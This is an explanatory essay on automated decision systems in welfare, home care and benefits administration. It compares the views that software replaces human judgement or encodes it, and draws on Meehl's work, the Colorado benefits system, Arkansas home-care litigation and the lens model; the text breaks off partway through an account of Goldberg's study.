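# Automated decision systems: whether they replace or encode human judgement, and what human review can do

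## Two descriptions of an automated decision

An automated decision system is software that makes a decision about a person, or produces a score or recommendation on which the decision largely rests. Welfare agencies use such systems to work out who qualifies for a benefit, lenders to approve or refuse loans, employers to reject applicants who lack a minimum qualification, and courts to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. Some of these systems only carry out a rule that officials wrote. Others use a statistical model that a computer has fitted to records of many past cases.

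People commonly describe automated decision systems in two ways. On the replacement view, an automated rule takes the place of human judgement and should be assessed like a new decision-maker, by asking whether it is more accurate, more consistent or cheaper than the person who used to decide. On the encoding view, the rule stores decisions that people made earlier, and the software applies them to cases those people never saw. The choice of description matters most when a decision is wrong, because someone who holds the replacement view will ask how often the system errs, while someone who holds the encoding view will ask who made the decision and when.

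### The parts of a decision system

An automated decision about a person has six parts. A person or a database first supplies the facts of the case, usually in the fixed fields of a form. A decision rule, which is a fixed procedure written by people or derived from data by a computer, then turns those facts into an outcome. The rule commonly produces a score, a single number, and the threshold is the score at which the outcome changes, for example from refusal to approval. The last two parts are the outcome and the route of appeal, by which the person affected can object and an official can override the system by substituting a different outcome.

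Each part of an automated decision involves its own human judgement, not only the rule. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan (2023) give an example in *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, a chapter of their textbook on fairness in machine learning. A form that helped determine who would get a state-provided caregiver asked about foot problems. An assessor visited one person and recorded no foot problems because the person was an amputee. This entry resulted from the form's design rather than a fault in the rule or the threshold, since the form's designers had not foreseen the case and had left the assessor no place to describe it.

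### One agency, three systems

An invented example illustrates the differences between systems. An agency allocates home care to elderly and disabled people in packages of ten or twenty hours a week. An assessor visits each applicant and scores how much help they need with six tasks (washing, dressing, getting out of bed, using the toilet, eating and taking medicines), with 0 for none, 1 for some and 2 for full help. The assessor also records age, diagnoses, past hospital stays and whether anyone else lives in the home. One applicant, an 81-year-old woman who lives alone, scores 2 each for washing and dressing, 0 for eating and 1 for each of the other three tasks.

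Suppose first that the agency has a written policy of adding up a person's points and giving ten hours for at least 4 points but fewer than 8, and twenty hours for 8 or more. Programmers put the policy into software. The woman has 7 points and gets ten hours.

Now suppose the agency never had such a policy. Its assessors set whatever hours seemed right to them after the visit. The agency takes 20,000 of their old files and trains a model to predict the hours an assessor would have set. The quantity a model is trained to predict is its target, and here the target is a past human decision. Assessors tended to be generous to people who lived alone, so the model's estimate for the woman is 16 hours. The agency gives the larger package to anyone whose estimate is 15 hours or more, so she gets 20 hours.

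In the third version, the agency links the same files to hospital records and trains a model to predict whether an applicant will enter hospital within twelve months. The agency gives ten hours when the predicted chance reaches 10% and twenty hours when it reaches 25%. The woman needs a lot of help but has no serious diagnosis or recent hospital stay. Her predicted chance is 8%, so she gets no hours.

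| | Written policy | Past allocations | Hospital admission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the rule | Officials' deliberation | Assessors' old files | Old files and hospital records |
| Target | None | Hours an assessor would have set | Admission within twelve months |
| The woman's score | 7 points | 16 hours | 8% chance |
| Thresholds | 4 and 8 points | 5 and 15 hours | 10% and 25% |
| Outcome | Ten hours | Twenty hours | No hours |

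Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan distinguish these three forms of automation. Under the written policy, the computer automates only the application of a rule that people had already made. With the past allocations, it works out a rule that reproduces people's informal judgements and then applies that rule in their place. The hospital version is an example of what Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan call predictive optimization, in which a computer finds the pattern in the data that best predicts some outcome and the organisation bases its decisions on the prediction. Here the computer automates the making of the rule, so it would still be predictive optimization if an assessor applied the finished rule by hand from a printed card.

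### The case for replacement

The oldest sustained argument for replacement comes from the American psychologist Paul Meehl's book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954). A later review of his work, *Clinical versus statistical prediction* (2005), credits him with putting the comparison at the centre of applied psychology and with showing, against many objections, that the problem was real. Meehl restated the argument with a colleague in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996). Suppose a clinician, parole board or admissions committee has a set of facts about a person and must make a forecast. They can think the facts over, perhaps with colleagues, or put them into a formula, table or computer program. Grove and Meehl hold, based on 136 comparative studies, that the second,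 mechanical method is almost always at least as accurate.

Grove and Meehl argue that nobody can use both a formula and human judgement at the moment of decision, though many practitioners say they do. If an equation predicts that an applicant will do well in dental school and the dean's committee predicts the opposite, the school must still either admit or reject the applicant. The home-care agency faces the same choice when an assessor thinks a client needs twenty hours and the formula gives ten, so it needs to know which of the two does better over many cases. That record matters even though each case is unique. A patient considering a risky operation wants to know how often patients recover or die, and would not accept a surgeon's answer that statistics do not apply to a unique individual.

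Exceptions are harder to handle. In Meehl's example, a formula gives a professor a probability of .84 of going to the cinema on Friday, and the researcher then learns that the professor has broken a leg and is immobilised in a hip cast. The researcher should obviously drop the formula. But most alleged exceptions are not like this, as Grove and Meehl show with simple arithmetic. Where the clinician and the formula agree, they are right equally often. If clinicians were usually right when they departed from the formula, they would therefore do better than it overall. They do not, so their departures tend to be mistaken. Grove and Meehl see a gap in this argument. Some disagreements are unintended and come from a clinician weighing the same facts inconsistently, and these could hide a smaller number of deliberate departures that were justified. Grove and Meehl knew of no study that had separated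 the two, and provisionally advised overriding a formula only on very clear grounds.

A second argument concerns consistency. *Noise*, a book by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, defines noise as "variability in judgments that should be identical", according to Harvard Law School's *Noise*, a notice of the book. Its examples include doctors, judges and inspectors who decide differently in the morning and the afternoon. Two assessors might visit the woman of 81 in the same week, and one might give her twelve hours and the other twenty, though a change of assessor doesn't justify the difference. Next Big Idea Club's *Noise*, a summary of the book's main points, says algorithms don't vary in this way because the same inputs should always give the same output.

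That much is true of all three home-care systems, but it is a weaker recommendation than it looks. The reviewer in Prospect's *Signal failure* asks what the signal is if variation in judgement is noise. Kahneman and his co-authors reason in *Noise* that people who disagree cannot all be right, so variation must contain error. This presupposes a right answer, which is plausible for a diagnosis but much less so for the hours of care a society owes someone who cannot dress herself. *Noise* also explains little about how the algorithms work, a complaint that *Shutting Out Noise and Understanding Artificial Intelligence*, a notice in the Michigan Law Review, discusses at length. Consistency also removes only one kind of arbitrariness. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan borrow a distinction from Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman between decisions that people make haphazardly and decisions that rest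 on no good reason, however regularly people make them. A coach who always picks runners by the colour of their sneakers is consistent, and the home-care agency could be just as consistent in using a points table that nobody can defend.

Meehl's argument also has a limit that its admirers sometimes miss. Grove and Meehl separate the facts from the way of combining them, and their claim concerns only the combining. The facts themselves may be subjective. One of their examples is a 1941 scale for predicting how schizophrenic patients would respond to electroshock therapy. Its thirty items included psychiatrists' ratings of whether a patient had an "anal" or an "oral" character, and its developer set the weights by judgement after reading earlier studies. Another example, a 1928 parole study, took 21 factors that experts considered favourable or unfavourable and simply counted how many were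 present. These mechanical rules replaced one step in a human procedure, but human opinion supplied nearly everything that went into them.

### The case for encoding

The encoding view begins from those ingredients. Its best-known popular version is *Weapons of Math Destruction* (2016), in which the mathematician Cathy O'Neil argues that models contain their makers' opinions about what matters and what counts as success. *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, by the legal scholars Solove and Matsumi (2024), says that machines "hide the human element but do not eliminate it". It draws on Margot Kaminski, who lists the human choices behind any algorithm's design, goals, inputs and testing, and on Ifeoma Ajunwa, who compares such systems to the Mechanical Turk, a supposedly automatic chess player with a person inside the cabinet.

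The description is clearly correct for the agency's written policy, because a committee decided that washing and eating should count equally and that 8 points should be the threshold. It fits the model trained on old files almost as clearly, since the extra hours for people who live alone came from the assessors' own generosity, although perhaps none of them ever stated it as a principle. It also fits the prediction of hospital admissions, though less obviously. An admission is an event rather than an assessor's opinion, but a manager chose to predict admissions instead of falls, loneliness or the exhaustion of relatives, and chose 10% as the threshold for care. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan go further and say that many attempts to predict an apparently objective target replicate human judgement "in disguise", because people have to decide what counts as an instance of the target.

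Sunstein, who argues for algorithms on grounds of consistency, accepts part of this. In a passage quoted by Solove and Matsumi, he grants that algorithms can encode or perpetuate discrimination when their inputs are based on it, and he puts his hope in properly constructed ones. So the two camps disagree mainly about what follows from a rule's origins, and less about the origins themselves. The replacement camp holds that human origins do no harm if the finished rule predicts well. Grove and Meehl suggest that a clinic without a formula should build one by pooling its experts' opinions, and they expect it to do as well as the experts or somewhat better.

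The encoding view goes too far if it implies that the software contains all of the earlier judgement. Nobody at the agency decided that a woman of 81 who cannot wash herself should get no care. A manager chose a target and a threshold, a computer fitted a set of weights, and together these produced a result that might well dismay the manager. Even a model that copies assessors closely may reach their usual answers in a different way, and then go wrong in cases where they would not have. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan say that models of this kind can be both too similar to human decision-makers and too different from them.

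### Objections to the comparison itself

Under both views so far, one can ask whether a person or a machine decides better. Solove and Matsumi object to that comparison. They describe two arguments that they find throughout law and policy. The "Awful Human Argument" is that people decide badly and machines can do better. The "Better Together Argument" is that machines improve the people who use them. Solove and Matsumi reply that human and machine decisions differ in kind, so the faults of one are not evidence in favour of the other.

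They give several reasons. Software gives more weight to what an organisation can count, and leaves out much of what an assessor would notice in someone's kitchen. Decisions about people also involve moral weighing, which they say algorithms cannot at present do: a model may predict whether an offender will reoffend, but it cannot settle how much that prediction should count in the sentence. Many such decisions have no correct answer against which to measure accuracy. They also reverse the usual argument about noise, and argue that inconsistent bias does less damage than consistent bias. An assessor's prejudice harms the people on her own round, and her colleagues may not share it, whereas the same prejudice in a model affects every applicant. Against the hope that people and machines will correct each other, they cite automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's output without enough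 checking.

Grove and Meehl anticipated some of this. They point out that a clerk can code anything an assessor can write down, that a formula can then use it, and that whether the uncoded remainder would have improved the prediction is a factual question. They also argue that choosing an intervention always involves a prediction. An agency sends a carer for ten hours a week because it expects some good to come of it, and that expectation can be sound or unsound. This is a fair reply, but it leaves open which good the agency ought to pursue. Nor does a model of hospital admissions estimate what the hours of care would achieve, since it predicts only who is likely to be admitted.

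The way Solove and Matsumi state their argument about morality fits awkwardly with their own remarks about hidden humans. If people shape a system at every stage, it already contains value judgements, but the software cannot make a new one when a case calls for it. Officials can, because they have discretion, the lawful freedom to choose between outcomes after weighing the circumstances of a case. Removing that discretion is a real loss, though applicants may have reason to welcome it in a badly run office.

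### The comparison with a bureaucracy

Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan reject the comparison on other grounds. They say it wrongly assumes a lone human decider. That assumption underlies a familiar defence of machine learning, which is that models may be opaque and biased, but so are people, and nobody demands a record of what happens in a loan officer's brain. Organisations seldom leave hiring, credit or admissions to one person's discretion. They have formal rules, divide responsibilities and involve several people in each case, partly because individual judgement is subjective and inconsistent. They often also have procedural protections, which require officials to decide openly and on relevant information, and which let people challenge a decision and have it corrected.

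The home-care model should therefore be compared with the whole office as it worked before. That office had an assessor, and it may also have had a supervisor who read her reports, a letter setting out reasons and a panel that heard complaints. The argument that people cannot explain themselves either is then no longer convincing. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan quote the legal scholar Katherine Strandburg, who holds that institutions demand reasons from officials precisely because human minds are inscrutable and prone to error. The duty to give reasons never depended on people being able to report their own thought processes, and it still applies when an organisation uses software.

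This is the most useful of the positions for public agencies, but the three authors concede that bureaucracies can be as capricious as individuals and much more dehumanising. Deliberation does not guarantee sensible rules either. They cite work by Rebecca Johnson and Simone Zhang on American housing authorities, which gave veterans priority over households with especially heavy rents, although helping those households seems closer to the policy's basic aim. The authorities rarely stated their reasons, so it is hard to tell afterwards whether they intended this. Building a model would at least have required them to name a target. The procedural comparison therefore sets a standard that the older system may also fail.

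### Who must answer, and how the rule changes

On the replacement view, whoever chose the system is accountable for it and owes evidence that it works. Every method makes mistakes, so a single wrong allocation proves little, and the agency answers for the error rate. On this view, adapting a system to a new setting also requires measurement. Grove and Meehl advise a clinic that doubts a borrowed formula to count its hits and misses over a few hundred cases, which a trainee or a supervised clerk can do, and to build a local formula if the borrowed one performs badly. They add that a clinician's private rule of thumb is at least as likely to be unsuited to a new setting, and that clinicians seldom record how often they are right. This advice only works where hits and misses can be counted. The agency can count hospital admissions, but it has no equivalent count for whether ten hours was the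 right amount.

On the encoding view, the people who must answer for a decision also include the committee that drew up the points table, the assessors whose files trained the model, and the manager who picked admissions as the target. Some of them will have left, and others will not know that their decisions are still in use. Automation makes them harder to find, and Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan observe that a decision by software can look as if no one had made it. On this view, the system adapts only when someone makes a new decision. An assessor who noticed that local families had moved away and could no longer help their parents would have started to give more hours, but the stored rule stays the same until someone with authority notices this and changes it.

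If the bureaucracy is the right comparison, the organisation must answer for the system's decisions, and reporting an error rate is not enough. In consequential cases, Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan want the organisation to explain how the system's target relates to goals that those affected can share, to validate the system's accuracy and to give people some means of recourse. They note that organisations are often reluctant to do this because such protections reduce the savings that made automation attractive. The organisation would also have to give reasons for changing a rule, and make the change through the same open process as the rule itself. Solove and Matsumi would add that some changes should not wait for a new rule, because good decisions sometimes require an exception for a particular person.

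None of these positions settles what is true of a particular system, since the three systems gave the woman of 81 different answers for different reasons. Finding out means answering three questions about that system. The first is whose judgement is in the rule: a committee's, an assessor's, or that of a manager who chose a target and a threshold. The second is what people lost or added when they put that judgement into the rule, by translating a policy into code or by fitting a model to old files. The third is who can change the rule, for one applicant or for all of them.

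## Written rules turned into software

Officials write a policy for people, who can ask a colleague what a phrase means or settle it when a case comes up. A programmer needs the answer before the first case arrives, and if the policy doesn't give one, has to invent it or find somebody who will. This applies even to the home-care agency's written policy, which looks like the simplest of its three systems because officials had agreed on the points and thresholds before any programmer saw them.

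### From a clause to code

Turning a written policy into software has five stages, although agencies often run them together. Policy staff interpret the text, an analyst writes a specification that restates the policy in terms exact enough to program, and programmers write the code. In benefits systems the code often has two parts, described in *Technological Due Process* (Citron, 2008): decision tables that hold the policy, and a "rules engine" that applies them. Testers then run invented cases and compare the results with those they expect. Testing can miss errors because a tester who has misread the policy in the same way as the programmer will accept the wrong result as correct. Finally, staff configure the system by choosing settings, such as menu options and default answers, which they can change later without rewriting the program.

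Suppose the agency's handbook gives one point for a task if the applicant "needs help on most days". The assessor's form has a box for each of the last seven days, in which she enters "hands-on", "reminder" or "none". A programmer might code the clause like this:

```
help_days = 0
for each of the last 7 days:       # A: one week stands for normal life
    if entry is "hands-on":        # B: a reminder is not help
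        help_days = help_days + 1
    if entry is blank:             # C: a missing answer means no help
        do nothing
if help_days >= 4:                 # D: "most" means 4 days out of 7
    points = 1
else:
    points = 0
```

The handbook left open all four choices marked A to D. Suppose a man has 3 points from other tasks and needs 4 to get ten hours of care. In the week before the visit, a neighbour handed him his tablets on three days and phoned to remind him on two. He managed alone on one day, and the assessor left one box empty. The program counts three days of help, so he gets no point and no care. He would have got the ten hours if the programmer had counted the reminders, making five days, or had counted the empty box as a day of help. A fifth choice, to record the help he received, was made in the form and doesn't appear in the code. The policy concerns the help he needs,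 but a man with no neighbour to help him would score zero.

To get home care through Medicaid, the American public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, a person must need the level of care that a nursing home or similar institution provides. Federal law requires this test but leaves each state to define it. *Calculated Need*, a 2025 report by Osman, Paul and Weil for the advocacy group Upturn, compares the algorithms of five jurisdictions that use the same questionnaire. For each daily activity, such as dressing, an assessor rates the person on a scale that starts at 0 for full independence. The report compares the algorithms' results for one person in Missouri, using that person's anonymised answers.

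| | Lowest rating that counts for a daily activity | Result for the same person |
|---|---|---|
| Washington, DC | 1 (help with setting up) | Not eligible: 7 points, 9 needed |
| Nebraska | 2 (supervision) | Eligible |
| New Jersey | 3 (limited assistance), or 2 with certain cognitive problems | Not eligible |
| Missouri | 3, but 1 for eating | Not eligible: 9 points, 18 needed |

A person who had had a stroke and was incontinent received home care for years, until Missouri changed its algorithm. In Mississippi the same person's answers earned 87.5 points, well above the 50 needed. Washington counts even the mildest need for help but still turns this person down, because a rating of 1, 2 or 3 earns only one point there. A system's definition of help is therefore not enough to judge how generous the system is. Some of the variation is legitimate, since each state may set its own policy. Osman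 and colleagues trace the differences both to the states' regulations and to later choices by agencies and their vendors, but the comparison doesn't separate the two.

### One speed limit, 52 programs

*Do Robots Dream of Electric Laws?* (2013), by Lisa Shay, Woodrow Hartzog, John Nelson and Greg Conti, offers a cleaner comparison because it had 52 programmers automate the enforcement of the same law, on speed limits. According to Practical Ethics' *Strict-ish liability?*, each programmer worked alone on a program that used a sensor's record of a car's speed over an hour-long commute to count violations and issue mock tickets. The results ranged from no tickets to one for every sensor reading above the limit. Few laws look easier to code, since the program only has to compare two numbers.

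Part of the difficulty was that the law was not written for continuous measurement. In an example that Practical Ethics quotes from the paper, the programmers had to decide whether a long run of sensor readings above the limit was one offence or many. Programs written from a legally reviewed specification agreed more closely, but still not completely. The programmers had no legal training, so an agency with lawyers ought to do better, but only if the lawyers settle the open questions before the programmers reach them.

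Some agencies now use AI for part of the work of turning written rules into software. *Evaluation as Due Process*, by Ho, Martin and colleagues, quotes one state agency's claim that its system "taught itself" the state's eligibility rules. If a language model turns "most days" into four days out of seven, as a programmer might, perhaps nobody will notice that the rule could be read differently. To check that a system applies the rules correctly, an agency would need test cases with agreed outcomes. Where the rules are open to interpretation, someone with authority would have to settle those outcomes first.

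### Colorado's benefits system

Colorado launched the Colorado Benefits Management System, which covers Medicaid, food stamps and cash welfare, in September 2004. State programmers filled in the decision tables, and a contractor, EDS, built the rules engine. According to Citron, programmers had put more than 900 incorrect rules into the system by April 2007. She cites the state's release notes, which record corrections, so the figure leaves out any wrong rule that nobody had yet found.

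One of the rules imposed income and asset limits, which neither federal nor state law authorised, on patients with breast or cervical cancer. Another made pregnant women ineligible for Medicaid because they were "not in an approved facility". Other errors granted benefits wrongly, such as food stamps for college students who worked less than the required twenty hours a week. About 2.93% of the state's food stamp decisions were wrong before the launch, compared with 7.42% in 2005, when the national rate was 5.48%. The state auditor found at least one error in 72% of a sample of food stamp applications and in 41% of a sample of Medicaid cases.

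These rates include mistakes of every kind, and Citron blames many, but not all, of them on the translation of written rules into code. Part of her legal complaint is that outsiders could not tell which mistakes came from translation. A family that lost its food stamps had no ready way to find out whether a caseworker had entered a wrong fact or a programmer had written a wrong rule, and an appeal about the facts does not correct the rule.

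Citron gives several reasons why policy changes when it is turned into code. Programmers seldom know the policy area well, and the consultancy Deloitte, which reviewed the Colorado system in 2005, attributed some of the incorrect rules to programmers' misreadings. Programmers also prefer questions with a yes or no answer. Federal law limited unemployed, childless adults to three months of food stamps, with six exceptions that referred to further exceptions. A programmer might well be tempted to code only the three-month limit. Menus can also change policy, as in 2005, when Florida's online benefits form had no option for a relative applying on a child's behalf, although state law allowed such applications. Caseworkers could not correct this because people could apply only through the form.

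American agencies must usually publish a proposed rule and let the public comment before they adopt it. Citron argues that programmers who alter a rule in code have in effect made a new one without this procedure. She adds that because the code is hard to inspect, programmers have great discretion over policy and courts can hardly review how they use it. Her argument is strongest for rules like the cancer limits, which contradicted a clear legal text. It is harder to apply to "most days", because any version of the code would add something to the policy and an agency could not reasonably consult the public on every addition.

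The state still uses the system. The Georgetown Center on Poverty and Inequality (2026) reports that in 2008 the state repaid the federal government $9.4 million over food stamp errors, and that a moderately complex application could take a county worker through 80 screens. Colorado Center on Law and Policy's *Reform the Colorado Benefits Management System* (2025) puts the state's payments to Deloitte, which has maintained the programming since 2018, at $30 million to $50 million a year.

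### Home care in Arkansas

Colorado's programmers had a detailed policy to translate, but Arkansas had none for its home-care hours because nurses had always set them. According to Legal Aid of Arkansas' *ARChoices*, a fact sheet by the lawyers who later sued the state, a nurse used to visit each applicant, ask about 30 questions and decide how many hours of care to give. In 2013 the state introduced a questionnaire of more than 280 questions, but the nurse still decided. From 2016 the nurse only filled in the answers, and software sorted the applicant into one of 23 groups. Everyone in a group got the same number of hours.

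The state's Department of Human Services reviewed the change in May 2016 and found that 47% of recipients, about 4,000 people, had lost hours. Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy, went from 56 hours a week to 32 although her condition had not changed. The amputee whom an assessor recorded as having no foot problems had also applied to this programme. Legal Aid of Arkansas says the department itself chose the number of hours for each group and admitted in court documents that it had lost the data behind those numbers. At a federal trial in 2016, the method's designer, Brant Fries, worked out one client's group, and his result differed from that of the department's software.

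Seven recipients sued in a state court in January 2017. They alleged that the algorithm had cut their hours by an average of 43%, and the state's Supreme Court upheld a temporary order protecting them, according to Justia's summary of *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2017). By the Arkansas Department of Human Services' own account, the trial judge found in May 2018 that its public notice had not mentioned the specific nature and significance of the change, and barred it from using the formula for anyone until it had properly adopted the rule. The order affected about 8,000 recipients, the Associated Press (2018) reported.

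The department then adopted the same method as an emergency rule, without public comment. The trial judge held the department in contempt, but the Supreme Court reversed him in 2019 because, in the words of Justia's *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2019), the emergency rule was "properly promulgated". The Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reported a five-to-two vote. The recipients' earlier win therefore concerned how the department adopted the formula, not whether the formula gave them enough care. Similar disputes continue elsewhere, including a case against Nebraska listed by the National Health Law Program (2026). The plaintiff's side says the algorithm in the state's new assessment system cuts home care for many people.

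### Rules, standards and who holds discretion

Arkansas had replaced a standard with a rule. "Drive at a reasonable speed" is a standard, and "drive no faster than 55 miles an hour" is a rule. In 1992 the legal scholar Louis Kaplow explained the difference as one of timing. Legislators decide what a rule requires before anyone acts, whereas a judge or official decides what a standard requires afterwards, when a case arises. A rule therefore takes more work to write and less to apply, and the extra work is worthwhile when many similar cases will come up. *Technological Due Process* draws on this literature to help agencies decide whether to automate.

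Software can't apply a standard directly. Either someone must first turn it into a rule, or the designers must leave the decision to a person. Florida did the latter with its time limit on cash assistance, which the state could extend in cases of "hardship". A caseworker interviewed the applicant by telephone, decided whether the circumstances amounted to hardship and entered the answer before the software took over. This saves less money than full automation, but it leaves the judgement with someone who has heard the applicant. *When is automated decision making legitimate?* argues that discretion is most useful where an organisation cannot say in advance everything that should count.

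When designers leave officials no room for judgement, discretion moves to the people who turn the law into software. *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Mark Bovens and Stavros Zouridis, 2002) describes this shift using Dutch agencies that handled student grants and traffic fines. In a street-level bureaucracy, officials meet the public and decide each case. In a screen-level bureaucracy, they still handle cases, but a computer guides and limits what they can do. In a system-level bureaucracy, the software decides routine cases, and the remaining staff mostly maintain it, manage the process or answer questions from the public. They have almost no discretion over individual cases, while each choice made in writing the software settles thousands of cases at once.

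The people who turn written rules into software don't have to work for the agency. Osman and colleagues found that vendors' decisions about how to phrase and score questions often narrow the definition in a state's regulations. Legislators can question the head of an agency about a regulation, but they may never learn that a contractor required a rating of 3 where a 2 would have satisfied the regulation.

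### How a form shapes an official's reasons

A tool can limit discretion even when an official still makes the decision. Disability examiners at the US Social Security Administration must use its Electronic Claims Analysis Tool, or eCAT, when they first decide a claim. Its screens and required fields take them through the five steps that a regulation prescribes, and it produces a standard document explaining the decision. Judges who later review the claim rely on that document. Talbert (2026), in *When Government Algorithms Quietly Become Rules*, argues that if the tool makes a lawful line of reasoning difficult or impossible to enter, the examiner won't record it, and a judge will have no reason to ask why it is missing.

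Talbert, a data scientist writing in a personal capacity, thinks some of these designs amount to unannounced rules. American courts ask whether an agency's action binds officials in practice, and a required field can bind them as firmly as a written instruction. He limits the argument to tools that meet three conditions: officials must use them for decisions about benefits, liberty or other protected interests; they restrict lawful reasoning across cases; and they shape the record on which courts rely. He thinks agencies should disclose the main design features of such tools and consider consulting the public before major changes.

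An agency can answer that federal law exempts its internal procedures from consultation, and that every form directs its user's attention to some things over others. Talbert's evidence on eCAT is also thin. His example is an update that stopped examiners from "inadvertently" basing a decision on a particular rule in the regulations. The update may have changed outcomes, but it may equally have prevented a legal mistake, and he gives no figures. He concedes that his other example is stronger. US Immigration and Customs Enforcement reconfigured its risk assessment tool, without a new regulation, to remove the option to recommend release. One study he cites estimated that this halved the number of releases.

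### Rules that nobody adopted

The encoding view fits the home-care agency's points table and the removal of the release option, which somebody at the immigration agency must have ordered. It fits much less well where the code contains things that nobody with authority decided. The programmer who excluded reminders made a decision without the authority to make it. In many cases, no one decided anything. It is hard to believe that anyone in Colorado thought pregnant women should lose Medicaid for not being in an approved facility. *The Automated Administrative State* (2020) attributes the erroneous rules in benefits systems more often to mistake or inattention.

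Arkansas had both problems. The discrepancy at the 2016 trial arose because the software vendor had used a version of the algorithm that did not account for diabetes. Fries did not consider this an error because New York used the same version, but Arkansas officials had not knowingly chosen it. The vendor had also coded cerebral palsy incorrectly, which its president called a mistake. This error gave hundreds of people the wrong number of hours, mostly too few.

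Much of the encoding view's usefulness comes from the expectation that someone considered the matter behind an automated outcome and can be asked for reasons. When the outcome comes from a coding mistake, there is no such person, and the agency has to explain instead why no one checked. A defender of the view could correctly say that mistakes are human too, but this defence gives up that expectation.

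An official can evidently adopt a rule without having judged what is in it. The emergency rule gave the Arkansas method legal authority, although the head of the responsible division and senior members of his staff had testified that they did not understand the algorithm and knew of nobody in the department who could explain it.

### The case for uniform application

People who favour coded rules can point to problems with the human discretion they replaced. Arkansas officials said that the nurses' system had invited favouritism and arbitrary decisions, though recipients replied that the state had no evidence of this. Citron cites research by Evelyn Brodkin, who found that welfare officials make their own policy where the official text is ambiguous or contradicts itself, and they too do so without public consultation. A formula at least removes differences between nurses' decisions. *When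 is automated decision making legitimate?* adds that people can plan their lives better when they know how an organisation will treat them. An agency can also correct a wrong rule for everyone at once, which it can't do with the habits of several hundred nurses.

This is a strong argument against returning to unguided discretion. But a uniform rule treats people alike only if assessors describe them alike. Kevin De Liban, a lawyer for the Arkansas recipients, said that the same people got wildly different scores at different visits although their condition hadn't changed. Fries answered that studies suggest this rarely happens. When it does, the effect can be large, because for some people a 3 instead of a 4 on a single item meant dozens fewer hours of care a month.

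An error in the software also persists until somebody corrects it centrally. A Denver newspaper reported in May 2005 that Colorado's system was wrongly refusing benefits to cancer patients, but programmers did not fix the rule until March 2007. While such errors lasted, caseworkers entered fictitious data to get round them, so whether a family received the right benefit could again depend on its caseworker.

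## Models trained to imitate past human decisions

An agency with no written policy usually still has records of what its staff decided. A computer can derive a rule from those records and apply it to new applicants without anyone having to write the rule down or even be able to state it. Developers turned to this method partly because an earlier one had failed. According to *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, programmers used to ask experts how they reached their decisions and wrote the answers into "expert systems". These failed for many reasons, including that people can't always explain their reasoning. It proved easier to collect people's decisions on many examples and train an algorithm to predict them. Australia's tool for allocating aged care, for instance, rests partly on experts' scores.

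### From old files to a rule

In the home-care agency's second system, the facts in each old file are the inputs and the assessor's hours are the target. The simplest way to connect them is linear regression. The estimate is a weighted sum of the recorded facts, and the computer chooses the weights that make the squared differences between its estimates and the assessors' hours as small as possible in total. Suppose that age, diagnoses and hospital stays turn out to make no difference, and the result is:

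```
hours = 4 + (1 x points) + (5 if the applicant lives alone)
```

For the 81-year-old woman, who has 7 points, this gives an estimate of 16 hours. If her daughter lived with her, the estimate would be 11 hours and she would get 10. The five-hour allowance for living alone is an average of the assessors' past decisions, and perhaps none of them ever had that figure in mind.

The regression leaves out anything in the assessors' decisions that has no regular connection with the recorded facts. Some of this is inconsistency, but an assessor may also have given somebody extra hours because she saw burnt pans in the kitchen, which the form had no box for. The regression cannot separate the two and drops both.

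### The lens model

Whether the model is more accurate than the person it imitates depends on which loss is larger. Psychologists analyse this with the lens model, which goes back to Egon Brunswik. A judge cannot observe the outcome directly and has to infer it from cues, such as test scores or answers on a form. Both the outcome and the judge's decisions can then be written as weighted sums of the same cues, each with something left over. In 1964 Ledyard Tucker put the relation between them into one equation:

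```
r = G·Re·Rs + C·√(1 − Re²)·√(1 − Rs²)
```

All five terms are correlations. A correlation of 1 means two quantities rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means they have no straight-line relationship.

- **r** is the judge's accuracy, the correlation between the judgements and the actual outcomes.
- **Re** is the predictability of the outcome, the correlation between the outcomes and the weighted sum of cues that best predicts them.
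- **Rs** is the judge's consistency, the correlation between the judgements and the weighted sum that best reproduces them. This second weighted sum is the model of the judge.
- **G** is the match between the two weighted sums. It is high when the judge gives the cues roughly the weights they deserve.
- **C** is the correlation between the two remainders, the part of the outcomes and the part of the judgements that the weighted sums don't explain.

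The model of the judge applies its weights with perfect consistency, so its Rs is 1 and the second term of the equation is zero. *Man versus Model of Man* (Goldberg, 1970) showed that the model's accuracy is therefore G·Re.

For a judge with an Re of 0.6, an Rs of 0.8 and a G of 0.9, the model's accuracy is 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54. The judge's accuracy is the sum of the two halves of the equation, 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.432 and C × 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48C. The judge and the model are equally accurate when C is 0.225. The judge is less accurate than the model when C is 0.1 (0.48) and more accurate when C is 0.3 (0.576).

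C stands for valid knowledge that the model cannot capture. It is above zero when the judge uses a relevant fact that is missing from the record, like the burnt pans or the broken leg in Meehl's cinema example. It is also above zero when she combines recorded facts in a way that a weighted sum can't reproduce, for example by treating a fall as serious only in someone who lives alone. Rs falls when a judge is erratic, but also when she consistently follows a rule that isn't a weighted sum, so a low value doesn't prove that she is careless.

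### Clinicians and their models

Goldberg, a psychologist, was interested in decisions for which nobody has good records of the outcome. His example was a psychologist at a suicide prevention centre who estimates from a telephone call how likely the caller is to attempt suicide, and who only occasionally learns what happened. Goldberg thought it sensible to fit a formula directly to outcomes where they are available. Where they are not, a model fitted to the psychologist's own estimates might still be more accurate than the psychologist.

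Goldberg could only test this on a task with known outcomes. He used personality test profiles, each with 11 scores, that Paul Meehl had collected from 861 psychiatric patients at seven hospitals and clinics. Each patient had a clear diagnosis of either psychosis or neurosis. Meehl had asked 29 clinical psychologists to rate every profile from least to most psychotic. Goldberg fitted a regression to each clinician's ratings, without using the diagnoses, and then compared the clinician's ratings and the model's predictions with the diagnoses.

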